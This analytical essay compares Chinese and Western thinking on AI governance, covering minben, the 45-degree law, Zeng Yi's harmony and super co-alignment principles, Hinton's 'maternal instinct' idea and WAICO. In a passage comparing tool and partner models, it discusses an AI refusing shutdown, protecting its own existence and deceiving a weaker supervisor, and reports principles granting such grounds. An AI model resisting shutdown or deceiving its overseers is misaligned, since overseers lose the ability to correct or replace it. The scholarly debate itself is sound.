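If 人类权益 means the combined interests of humankind, her objection is one small interest outweighed by the lives of many others. The Initiative's paragraph on privacy helps her little, because it opposes the theft, leaking and "other illegal collection and use" of personal information, and the use would meet that requirement if a law permitted it.

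The classical tradition offers her more. Li quotes Mencius's rule that a good ruler would not kill one innocent person even to gain the whole world, which he reads as affirming the value of every individual life. That rule protects her life but probably not her records. Zhou Guidian (2011), in *中国传统民本观*, instead concludes from *minben* that rulers should listen to the people, avoid trusting a majority too readily, and consult so that they can look after the minority. He warns that voting can become a dictatorship of the many over the few. On his account, the health service would owe the woman a hearing and perhaps some accommodation, but not a veto.

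Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, comes closest to combining the two approaches. CGTN (2024), the English channel of China's state broadcaster, reports that he traces people-centred AI to *minben* and also draws on Western discussions of human rights. He wants AI to respect individual rights and promote collective well-being. In the woman's case the service cannot fully do both, and CGTN does not report which he would put first.

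Someone using the OECD or EU texts would begin with the woman's rights and ask the service to show that the override is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The service might well succeed, since European data protection law allows some uses of health records for public health without the patient's consent. Many Western utilitarians would also make the same calculation as the Chinese official. Both approaches could therefore allow the system to use her records. They differ on whether the service must justify its decision to her personally, and on whether she can take it to court if she finds the justification inadequate.

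### Development as a moral claim

If AI should serve people's welfare, then delaying it can also do wrong. This is the moral case for development, and it has four premises:

1. Poverty, illness and lack of schooling are harms, and leaving people in them has a moral cost even if nobody caused them.
2. AI can reduce these harms.
3. Access to AI is very unequal, and every country has an equal claim to develop and use it.
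4. Some safety measures make access more unequal.

A safety measure that blocks development therefore harms people, and its supporters need to show that it prevents something worse. This does not mean that development should always take priority over safety.

For the second premise, Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who has signed IDAIS statements, cited an analysis in July 2024 that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. He said it would harm only a small number, according to Xinmin's *携手合作弥合数字鸿沟* (2024). The figure of 134 matches a 2020 study in *Nature Communications* by Vinuesa and colleagues, who also found that AI might hinder 59 targets, more than a third of the total. Their numbers came from experts' judgments of published research, so they describe what AI might do, not its measured effects.

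The third premise has firmer support. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in a report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum, write that countries of the Global North have 75 percent of the world's most powerful supercomputers and Africa has less than 1 percent. They add that AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich countries, relative to income per person. Of 193 UN members, 118 took part in none of the seven main international initiatives on AI governance. The report's writing group came from Chinese institutions, but Zeng Yi led the programme behind it jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, so concern about unequal access is not confined to the Chinese side.

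Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the measure. Zeng and colleagues complain that rich countries write the standards and so raise latecomers' compliance costs, and they also criticise export controls. An export ban on chips can keep a poorer country from building a data centre, but a rule that the few companies with the most powerful models must test them for dangerous abilities would hardly affect a rural clinic that wants software to read X-rays.

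Critics can object that the argument lets speed override caution. The benefits of releasing a system now are visible and easy to count, while the danger of losing control of a later one is uncertain, so a company or ministry in a hurry can always cite the needs of the poor to justify going ahead. Poor countries mostly need cheap access to existing models, and a faster race between the largest laboratories does little to provide it. If the race ended in catastrophe, poor countries would suffer too, despite having had no say in the race.

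Defenders of the development argument can reply that they only want the losses from delay to be counted. Some Chinese texts support this reply. Zeng and colleagues complain about inequality but also want international mechanisms that can suspend hazardous research. They would make leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models and give poorer countries lighter duties, which answers much of the objection. Jiang (2026), in *New initiative advocates for global AI governance*, describes a similar position from 16 Chinese scientific associations, including the China Computer Federation. They make humanity's common well-being the fundamental principle of AI research and safety its "bottom line", and they list loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape as possible dangers.

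The associations' wording is more cautious than the government's, because a bottom line is something one does not trade away. The 2023 Initiative puts "equal emphasis" on development and security but does not specify what to do when one has to give way. The associations do not explain where their bottom line lies either, and a joint initiative is weak evidence of what their many members believe. Essays by individual scholars can be just as official in tone. *AI for good, co-creating the future* (Chen, 2026) covers people-centred governance, AI for good and equal rights for all countries without departing noticeably from the government's position. Chen is a vice president of Fudan University and runs a centre that promotes China's proposals on AI governance.

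### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

The 45-degree law is a technical version of the same balance. Yang and colleagues, among them Zhou, draw a diagram with an AI system's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical. Along a line that rises from the origin at 45 degrees, every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Systems below the line are more capable than they are safe, and the paper calls them "crippled AI". A red region far below the line, at the lower right, represents catastrophic and possibly existential risks, and a yellow line gives early warning before a system reaches that region.

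It is a law in the sense of a rule people ought to follow, not an observed regularity. The authors say that current development is far from the line because safety lags well behind. They allow "some flexibility" within a range but don't specify its size.

To put the rule into practice they propose three layers of methods, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The first layer fits a model to human values by training it on good examples. In the second, people can inspect and correct its reasoning while it works. In the third, the model examines its own choices by asking what would have happened had it acted differently. The paper then sets out five levels of trustworthiness, separate from the scale for general AI that Zhou presented in 2025:

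1. Perception: the system collects and interprets data accurately.
2. Reasoning: people can follow and check its steps.
3. Decision-making: its actions, especially in the physical world, fit human values, and people can monitor and adjust them.
4. Autonomy: it restrains and corrects itself when it works alone.
5. Collaboration: it works openly with people and other AI systems and can settle conflicts over values.

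In December 2024 the paper placed models such as Llama and Qwen at the first level and OpenAI's o1-preview at the second. The higher levels depend increasingly on the model's ability to reflect on its own conduct, which was the least developed of the three layers.

The diagram has two weaknesses. First, the paper gives no common unit for capability and safety. Changing the scale of either axis changes the angle, so nobody can measure whether a laboratory is on the line. Second, equal progress doesn't close the gap for systems that start below the line. If capability stands at 60 and safety at 20, and both improve by 30 points, safety is still 40 points behind. To close the gap, safety has to improve faster or capability has to improve more slowly.

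Yang and colleagues want better safety methods, and the four governance measures they list do not include slowing capability. Someone who wants to pause the most powerful models could accept the same diagram but draw the opposite conclusion about what to do next. Both sides can therefore easily endorse the 45-degree law, which makes it less useful for testing whether two scientists agree. In August 2026, Zhou's page at Tsinghua still described it as a law for balancing capability with safety.

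The paper gives fairly ordinary reasons for AI safety: unsafe AI could lose public trust, go against human values and endanger humanity, and safety is part of developing AI well. It also calls AI safety a "global public good" because the threats are global. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses nearly the same phrase for AI itself, describing it as an international public good. Treating safety as the public good implies that all countries should contribute to research that prevents disasters, while treating AI as the public good implies that the main wrong is keeping it from people.

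### Workers and poorer countries

Chinese and Western texts are most alike on work and on sharing the benefits of AI. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from the meeting that Xi opened in Shanghai, calls for training, new jobs and the protection of workers' "rights and dignity" as AI changes employment. The OECD principles also mention labour rights and dignity.

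The agreement is narrower on which rights workers have. Internationally recognised labour rights include the right to form independent trade unions, which China does not allow. Both views are compatible with retraining a warehouse worker replaced by a robot, but only the Western view is compatible with letting her organise a strike over it. A chair's statement also reflects the host's drafting, and delegates did not have to sign it to attend.

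Sharing AI with poorer countries has wider support. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, a few months after adopting an American one on AI for sustainable development. The 2026 Chair's Statement also calls for cooperation based on developing countries' "real needs". This is agreement between governments, but researchers on both sides endorsed the same aim in the report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh oversaw.

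The question of who within a poorer country should receive the benefits remains open. The declaration published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office in 2024 demands equal rights, opportunities and rules "for all countries". On those terms, a government could obtain cheap chips and free models, give them to its ministries and the police, and leave its villages as they were. The country would have received its equal share, but anyone who reads "people-centred" as a promise to each person, as Xu Chun and Yang Jinhai did, would have good reason to complain.

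## Harmony and coexistence between humans and AI

In the people-centred texts, AI is a tool that should serve human beings. Some Chinese scientists also ask how people should live with an AI that has interests of its own. Zeng Yi, who has written extensively on this question, argues that people and AI should live in harmony (和谐).

### Harmony without sameness

In the *Analects*, Confucius says that an exemplary person seeks harmony and not sameness (和而不同), while a petty person does the reverse. In another early text, the minister Yan Ying explains the difference to his duke by comparing it to making soup. A cook needs fish, vinegar, salt and plums as well as water, and nobody would eat water seasoned with more water. Likewise, a courtier who always agrees with the duke is no help to him, while a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan that the ruler likes.

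In *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony*, Chenyang Li (2014) identifies five features of Confucian harmony: the parts of a harmonious whole differ, there is tension between them, they cooperate, they change and grow as they do so, and they have to keep renewing the arrangement. Harmony also comes in degrees, as a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Li rejects the view that harmony is either rigid conformity or a conflict that people have learned to hide, a view that *Tension and harmony* finds in both East and West.

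Applied to AI, this idea of harmony requires people to change as well as machines, whereas alignment research usually tries to change only the machine. It does not require equality, since the duke keeps his authority after his minister has spoken. The soup in the analogy also has a cook, so anyone who wants harmony between humans and AI still has to explain who decides its terms.

### From harmony between institutions to harmony with machines

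Zeng published his Harmonious AI Principles in 2018. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), a set of slides, presents "Harmonious AI" as one of several schools of thought, including MIRI's "friendly AI" and the "human-compatible AI" of Russell's centre at Berkeley. So Zeng saw it as an alternative within an international debate, not as a view that every Chinese researcher held.

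Harmony has a more modest meaning in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, where it is mostly harmony among people. Zeng led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the principles on 25 May 2019. Under "Harmony and Cooperation", one of the 15 principles, disciplines, organisations and regions should work together and avoid a "malicious AI race". At the launch, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), Zeng hoped that institutions and countries would cooperate "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis".

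The principles also include "Control Risks", which calls for more controllable systems, and "For Humanity", which calls on developers to respect human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". That list would fit easily into a Western text. Tsinghua and Peking University endorsed the principles, as did an industry alliance whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. In June 2019 a national expert group issued its own principles, to which Zeng contributed. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), these begin with "harmony and friendliness" and also require AI to be controllable.

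Harmony with machines became the main subject in the *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng drafted with Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang. They regard today's AI as lifeless information processing, but they expect both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people in every mental ability, and superintelligence to be alive. These beings would live in a "symbiotic society" with humans, animals, plants, digital copies of people and other forms of life.

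The drafters assign duties to both AI and humans. AI should equal or exceed people in empathy, obey the law, and neither harm humans nor stand by while they come to harm. People should respect the privacy of AI, avoid discriminating against it, adapt their laws, and not do to an AI what they would not want it to do to them. All these duties depend on the assumption that a machine can be alive, and the drafters give no evidence for it. They call the text a preparation for the future and expect to revise it.

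### Why would a superintelligence protect people?

Zeng gave a darker reason for these plans in July 2023, when he briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI. Humanity had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", he said in *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), and doing so might take decades. Together with his later writing, the briefing suggests an argument in four steps:

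1. A superintelligence would surpass people in every mental ability, so they could not rely on forcing it to protect them.
2. It would therefore have to protect them for reasons of its own.
3. At present it would have none.
4. People therefore need to supply the reasons, partly by treating each other, other species and the environment better.

The fourth step is the weakest. Our treatment of gorillas will not affect how a machine indifferent to them treats us, unless the machine learns from our conduct how the strong should treat the weak. Zeng makes this assumption in a 2025 paper, where he and his colleagues write that human data and humanity's way of living with nature will shape how a superintelligence treats people. The assumption is plausible for a system that learns from human writing, but less so for one that can rewrite its own goals.

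The first three steps don't depend on that assumption, and they can also support not building the machine yet. Zeng partly accepts this. He signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, as MIRI notes. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says that people hope for a "super-altruistic" superintelligence but might get a "super-malevolent" one, and that it would be better to slow down. He also argues there from the survival of humanity as a whole, as Bengio and Hinton do, and brings in harmony only as a remedy.

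### "Super co-alignment", step by step

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a more technical version of the remedy. It begins with "superalignment", OpenAI's name for the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intentions. One existing approach uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In an early test, researchers trained GPT-4 with supervision from a GPT-2-level model and recovered much of GPT-4's ability.

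Zeng and his co-authors doubt that this would work with a superintelligence. It might deceive its weaker supervisor or lose any motive to remain a learner. They also object to the goal itself, because they think a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep conventional human values. They therefore redefine the task as "super co-alignment", in which humans and AI shape their values together. Their proposal runs roughly as follows:

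1. Developers start early, while people can still control the system. The paper compares this to teaching a child.
2. They give the system a sense of self. It perceives its own body, accumulates experience, recognises the harm its actions cause and knows what it can do.
3. The system uses this self to understand others. It infers what they think and want, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind, and it shares something of what they feel.
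4. Moral intuition grows out of this empathy, followed by moral reasoning, until the system helps others without instructions.
5. People supervise it from outside throughout. Automated tests look for conflicts between its values and theirs, interpretability tools trace the causes, and people correct the system or their own instructions. People set the red lines and keep the final decision.
6. Once AI reaches or passes the human level, it joins people in designing the values of their common society, and both sides keep adapting.

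The internal and external parts compensate for each other's weaknesses. Theory of mind helps a system understand what people want, but also helps it deceive them, so people need to supervise it from outside. Supervision alone may produce a machine that obeys rules without understanding why harm is bad, and such a machine can fail in situations the rules don't cover.

The paper cites two earlier studies for support and reports no experiments of its own. In those studies, researchers gave AI agents forms of empathy and imagination, and the agents put others' interests ahead of their own when the two conflicted. Zeng and his colleagues call these results initial, and the agents were far from superintelligent.

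The main gap in the argument is the move from a sense of self to care for others. A con artist understands his victims very well but does not care about them. A machine with a self may also put its own survival first, which would make it more dangerous than a machine without a self. The paper concedes that there is "no guarantee" that a superintelligence will live in harmony with people, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

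The sixth step also does not specify whose values count, and neither do the usual definitions of alignment. The paper includes no procedure for choosing who would represent humanity in negotiations with a superintelligence.

### A partner that nobody may switch off

All this is hard to reconcile with the official view, in which Xi wants AI to be a "trusted tool" under permanent human control. China's ambassador also stressed human control at the meeting where Zeng gave his briefing, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). Zeng's 2023 principles for AGI and superintelligence differ from permanent control on several points:

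| | A tool under permanent control | A partner in Zeng's 2023 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Ending its existence | People may do so whenever they choose | People should not threaten these AIs as a group for human benefit, except to avert an extreme existential risk |
| Protecting its own existence | A fault to remove | Something it should do, as long as it endangers nobody and the law does not condemn it |
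| Changing values | The machine adapts | Both sides adapt |
| Making laws | People make them | People and AI make them together |

Suppose a superintelligent system has run a city's power grid for years without breaking a law or hurting anyone, but refuses to shut down when the city wants to replace it with a cheaper system. TC260 lists refusal to shut down among the inherent risks of today's models, so the refusal would look like a dangerous failure. Under Zeng's principles, the system would have some grounds to refuse, and the city might need a better reason than saving money.

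Zeng can reply that the two positions apply at different times. In his Security Council briefing, he described current AI as tools without real understanding and wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. His slide deck *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* lists tools, partners, and competitors or enemies as possible long-term relationships between AI and people. He also writes that people must not give up "meaningful and sufficient" control.

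This reply only postpones the conflict. Someone would have to decide when a tool had come alive, and there is no accepted test for that. After that, either people would still make the final decisions, with AI as a junior partner, or human control would not be permanent. The 2025 paper calls for both human "ultimate decision" and jointly made values, but does not explain which should prevail.

Other Chinese scholars disagree about whether AI is a partner or a tool. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could form a harmonious society of several kinds of intelligence. Zhou Guoping, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that AI is a tool with "no real life, consciousness, emotions or moral sense". If he is right, people cannot have obligations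 to it. For a Marxist, this question may be secondary. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings*, argues that the benefits and risks of AI come from how people use it, and that this use ultimately depends on the mode of production.

### Scientists who would rather not build it

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued against pursuing "strong AI", meaning a machine with a mind at or above the human level, in a January 2018 article for the magazine of the China Computer Federation. He wrote that mainstream research had never aimed at strong AI and that progress on narrow tasks would not produce it automatically. Even if it were possible, he argued, serious researchers should not work on it because it could threaten human existence.

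Zhou's position avoids the conflict between partner and tool, since there would be no partner. But it depends on clearly distinguishing ordinary research from strong AI, which was easier in 2018, when most systems did one job, than it is now that a single model writes software and proves theorems. The article is evidence of what Zhou thought before such models existed, not necessarily of what he thinks today.

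In *人工智能风险研究*, Wang Yanyu (2020) warns that existing governance could hardly contain the risks of future AI, partly because innovation has no forbidden zones. Wang and Zhang, in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development from the Perspective of Science*, argue that people should not do everything that AI makes possible. They draw on traditional ideas such as governing technique by the Way (以道驭术) and following nature. The heritage Zeng draws on for harmony with machines can therefore also be used to justify restraint.

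Zhou Zhihua wanted researchers to stay away, but later statements by other scientists are more conditional. According to the Future of Life Institute, Andrew Yao signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence along with Bengio, Russell and Hinton. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably".

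*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a 2021 survey in China in which about 77 percent of participants thought that people should develop strong AI. About 68 percent thought it would pose an existential risk, and about 69 percent thought it could coexist harmoniously with humans. If everybody answered the last two questions, more than a third must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because something dangerous can still go well. The respondents were volunteers, many of them students and researchers whom the team reached through its own networks, so these numbers don't represent Chinese scientists as a whole.

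### Hinton's AI mothers

The closest Western counterpart to Zeng's proposal came from Geoffrey Hinton in August 2025. He told a conference that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it a "maternal instinct" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He said smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (quoted from CNN in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*). The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

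He has kept to the idea. TechCentral.ie (2026) mentions a Canadian radio interview from February 2026 and quotes his remark that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because one can fire an assistant but not a mother.

Hinton and Zeng both expect external control of a superintelligence to fail, and both want the machine to care about people for its own reasons. They also use the same biological model. Zeng and his colleagues trace morality to mammals' care for their offspring, which widened over time to mates, kin and societies. They published this four months before Hinton's speech. There is no sign that either borrowed from the other, and neither has shown how to make a machine care in this way.

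The 2025 paper and Hinton assign the roles of parent and child differently, however. In the paper, people are at first the parents, and AI is the child they teach. Hinton makes AI the mother and people the babies. As babies, people would have no duties and no need to improve their character, whereas Zeng asks them to revise their values and grant rights to AI. Hinton's arrangement would also protect human life better than it would protect human agency, because people could influence AI but wouldn't make the major decisions.

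Russell's approach is further from Zeng's. In an "assistance game", which he helped to develop, the machine is uncertain about what people want and learns it by working with them, so it has a reason to ask them and to let them correct it. Zeng and his colleagues discuss this method but think such approaches rely too much on human guidance. Zeng's machine would eventually help to decide what people value, rather than only learn it. Hinton is therefore closer to Zeng than to Russell on giving up human control, and Zhou Zhihua is far from Zeng.

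### Harmony as a slogan

Many Chinese readers know "harmony" as a political term. Hu Jintao made a "harmonious society" (和谐社会) a goal of the Communist Party in the 2000s, and internet users soon began to call posts deleted by censors "harmonised". A Western scientist who sees the word in an AI text may reasonably wonder whether it refers to coexistence with machines or to censorship. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) reports that the United States warned at the meeting against using AI to censor or repress people.

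Defenders of harmony can answer that deleting posts makes a society less harmonious, because censorship produces sameness, which Confucius contrasted with harmony. In a comment on the blog post *New Book by Chenyang Li*, Li writes that ministers must remonstrate with rulers and sons with fathers, and that harmony without creative tension has little value.

This defends the idea of harmony, but not every use of the word. In his slides, Zeng also traces harmony to the Japanese concept of *wa*, which he explains in a way that a censor could accept but Li could not, as unity and conformity in a group whose members put the community before their personal interests.

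Zeng's principles are better than this interpretation suggests. They protect the autonomy of both humans and AI, and he uses harmony to discuss humans, machines and nature, not to defend censorship. But the principles contain no duty to contradict the powerful. Under the 2023 principles, AI should follow human morality, comply with the law and reconcile conflicts through empathy, and an AI that always agreed with those in power could do all three. An AI that behaved like Yan Ying's good minister would openly tell a ministry that its plan was wrong, without deceiving anyone or resisting correction.

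### How much Confucianism explains

Confucianism is not a sufficient explanation for the views of Chinese scientists in general, or for Zeng's in particular. At least one study derives Chinese AI ethics from Confucian values, but this treats Chinese culture as more uniform than it is. Even in ancient China, Mohists and Legalists disputed the Confucian version of harmony. Among the modern scholars, Yuan starts from Marx, Wang and Ma from game theory, and Zhou Zhihua from the risk to human survival.

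Zeng draws on several traditions. His slides set the Confucian exemplary person beside Daoist and Buddhist ideals and the African philosophy of *ubuntu*. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues use the Ming philosopher Wang Yangming to interpret current AI. They write that a model has neither good nor evil before training, and that human data brings in both. Human feedback is then meant to teach the model to tell them apart, but they think a model cannot do this without real understanding. The next step in their argument, however, comes from Descartes, and their account of how morality developed comes from the American philosopher Patricia Churchland. The mechanism they propose would be much the same without Wang Yangming.

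A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that a tradition can influence people without making them uniform. Chinese has a familiar and respected word for different parties adjusting to one another, which may have made it easier for Zeng to ask what people should change about themselves, a question that Hinton's proposal leaves out. This claim covers only Zeng, and extending it to Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin would require evidence that they reason in the same way.

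## State responsibility and the role of scientists who advise the state

China's best-known AI safety scientists work at state universities and laboratories, and several advise the government. Their position is similar to that of Yan Ying, who contradicted his duke from inside the court. In official thinking, the state is the main guarantor of AI safety: it makes the rules, monitors companies, handles emergencies and negotiates with other countries, while experts supply it with knowledge.

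State responsibility combines a duty to citizens, a duty to other states and a right to be free from outside interference. The three differ most in who can complain when one is violated.

| Claim | Who owes it | Who benefits | Who can press for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting citizens from harm by AI | The state | Its own people | Mostly higher levels of the same state |
| Acting as a "responsible major country" (负责任大国) | A great power | Other states | Other governments, through diplomacy |
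| Non-interference | Foreign states and companies | The state | The state itself |

The duty to citizens has practical results. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Citizens can petition officials and even sue an agency, but the Communist Party leads both the courts and the ministries. The duty therefore resembles the older idea of *minben*, in which rulers must look after the people, who have little power to make them do so.

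The phrase "responsible major country" became common in Chinese diplomacy in the late 1990s, when China won praise for not devaluing its currency during the Asian financial crisis. China uses it to claim major-country status and accept obligations that go with it. According to MIRI, Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and two months later Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against "reckless competition among countries". The phrase's weakness is that each major country decides for itself what being responsible requires.

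Non-interference is not unique to China. The UN Charter contains a version of it, and many former colonies value it because they remember foreign interference. However, it can conflict with both duties. A state can invoke it to dismiss foreign criticism when it uses AI to harm its own citizens or when its AI is about to harm its neighbours.

### The sovereignty clause

In the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Foreign Ministry says that anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should "respect other countries' sovereignty" (尊重他国主权), strictly obey that country's laws and accept its legal jurisdiction. The ministry also opposes using technological superiority to manipulate public opinion, spread false information, or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order.

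Most governments would accept the Chinese Initiative's principle that suppliers must obey local law. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign companies on the same principle. The duty also applies to Chinese companies, which have not always met it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, partly because the companies behind it had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

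The sentence on manipulation is more contentious because "social order" has no agreed limits. If a foreign government floods a country with AI-generated lies before an election, almost everybody would call it interference. If a foreign chatbot truthfully answers a question about an event that the local government has banned from discussion, the answer is neither a lie nor manipulation in the ordinary sense, but it breaks local law and may well disturb what the government considers social order. The clause protects states from foreign technology but does not protect citizens who want such answers.

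Elsewhere in the Initiative, the ministry applies the same idea to the choice of rules. It says that countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their social system, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive groups to hold others back. A democracy that refused to share its most capable models with an authoritarian government would violate this principle, even if it acted out of concern for that government's citizens.

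### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has since helped found an institution on these principles. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents it as China's answer to the call of the Global South. By November, Xinhua counted 38 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories.

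According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, WAICO follows the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". SESEC traces this to the 2023 Initiative. A CGTN opinion piece from July 2025 had already placed non-interference at the core of the planned organisation's mission, alongside training and infrastructure for poorer countries.

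Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. Its purposes are:

- to develop AI that is human-centred and available to everyone;
- to expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment;
- to narrow the gap in access to AI;
- to deal with AI's risks together while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

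The agreement covers only civilian AI, and any state can join. Its only permanent organs are a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A member can leave with at least a year's notice. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China ratified it first, by a decision of the Standing Committee of its parliament on 6 November 2026.

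The arrangement treats governments as equals. Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, notes that each has one vote in the Council. She adds that the agreement provides for no permanent independent body of scientific experts, no compulsory arbitration of disputes, no limit on the share of the budget one donor may pay and no required public register of contributions. Members are supposed to settle disputes by consultation.

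For scientists, the missing expert body matters most. The Council may set up working groups, so it could still create one. Until then, researchers will mostly take part as members of national delegations or as staff, and a government that wants to play down a danger can send someone who agrees with it. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, at least gives researchers a place formally separate from the governments' own dialogue to assess the evidence.

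Defenders of WAICO can reply that independent experts are no use to a country without access to the technology they are assessing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. For a small country with no large AI company, sovereignty may be its best argument for having any influence. But WAICO gives that influence to the country's government, and the agreement gives the country's scientists no separate way to contradict their government.

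### Briefings, associations and advisory posts

Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the body of 24 leading Party officials, in April 2025. Three months later he publicly warned about loss of control, which Concordia AI considered notable because he had briefed such senior leaders. Outsiders don't know whether he raised loss of control in the briefing or how the leaders responded, because official accounts of these sessions typically name the lecturer and report what Xi said but don't publish the lecture.

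The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) offers a more regular channel. Its members introduced it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. At the World AI Conference that July, Huo Fupeng, an official of the state planning commission, said that several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first public confirmation by an official. The association's leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi.

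Its session at the conference suggests that ideas travel in both directions. A vice mayor of Shanghai opened the session. Huo singled out the 45-degree law from Zhou Bowen's laboratory as a leading Chinese example of thinking about advanced AI, so a rule written by scientists had reached the planning commission. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy under the industry ministry, warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Hinton and Bengio also spoke at the session, which was fairly open for a body meant to represent China abroad.

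CnAISDA is a coalition of institutions that depend on the government or work closely with it, and some of them also build or test AI models. It can publicise voluntary commitments by companies, but that is different from being able to enter a state laboratory and publish what it finds. Scientists at Britain's AI Security Institute aren't completely independent either, because the institute is part of the government, but it works under a parliament and a press that can embarrass its minister.

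Advisory posts give individual scientists a say in drafting rules. Xue chaired the national expert group that issued China's AI governance principles in 2019, and Zeng also served on it. Scientists in such posts can evidently express some public disagreement with official optimism. Zeng has said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and Yao has supported a conditional ban on building it.

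Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, is a milder example. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose founding chair is Fu Ying. She criticises American sanctions but also writes that Beijing has yet to publicly state a clear agenda for its new AI dialogue with Washington. She describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialist groups have most of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the power to act on it. She wants more systematic channels between them, and places where experts can "openly disagree" without political, regulatory or reputational consequences. She is writing here about contact between Chinese and American researchers, but a scientist advising a single government would need much the same protection.

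These examples concern dangerous machines and foreign policy, so we learn less from them about how an adviser could challenge the state's own use of AI. The public record does not establish whether China's leaders have rejected a scientist's warning, or what happens to an adviser who persists after a rejection. We can't tell from advisers' job titles whether they speak freely, so we need evidence about their behaviour.

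In 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance with a joint statement that set out more demanding responsibilities for researchers. According to the Chinese text, researchers should take a neutral, responsible and long-term view, contribute to policy, improve public understanding and guard ethical limits. A scientist who advises a ministry can do all this as long as the ministry is trying to control someone else's AI system, but staying neutral is much harder when the system belongs to the ministry.

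### The scientific societies and the American sanctions list

The 16 scientific societies that called safety the "bottom line" of AI research issued their initiative on 13 April 2026, under the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST). CAST, a mass organisation led by the Communist Party, describes itself as a bridge between the Party and the country's scientists. The societies also made demands about relations between states.

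In their bilingual text, the societies say they respect every country's right to take part in AI research and governance, and the governance path each country chooses to suit its national conditions. They oppose "technological hegemony" (技术霸权), academic barriers, exclusive "small circles" and unreasonable monopolies. In the English version they "strictly" oppose these things, but the Chinese has only 反对 ("oppose").

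Much of this comes from the government. The societies praise its 2023 Initiative in their preamble, and the "small circles" they mention closely resemble the exclusive groups the Foreign Ministry had objected to. They also promise to guide the public to a correct understanding of the technology's present stage and its risks. Public education is an ordinary task for a scientific society, but Chinese officials also use "guide" (引导) and "correct" (正确) when they talk about managing opinion. The passage offers little encouragement to scientists who want to alarm the public more than the government does.

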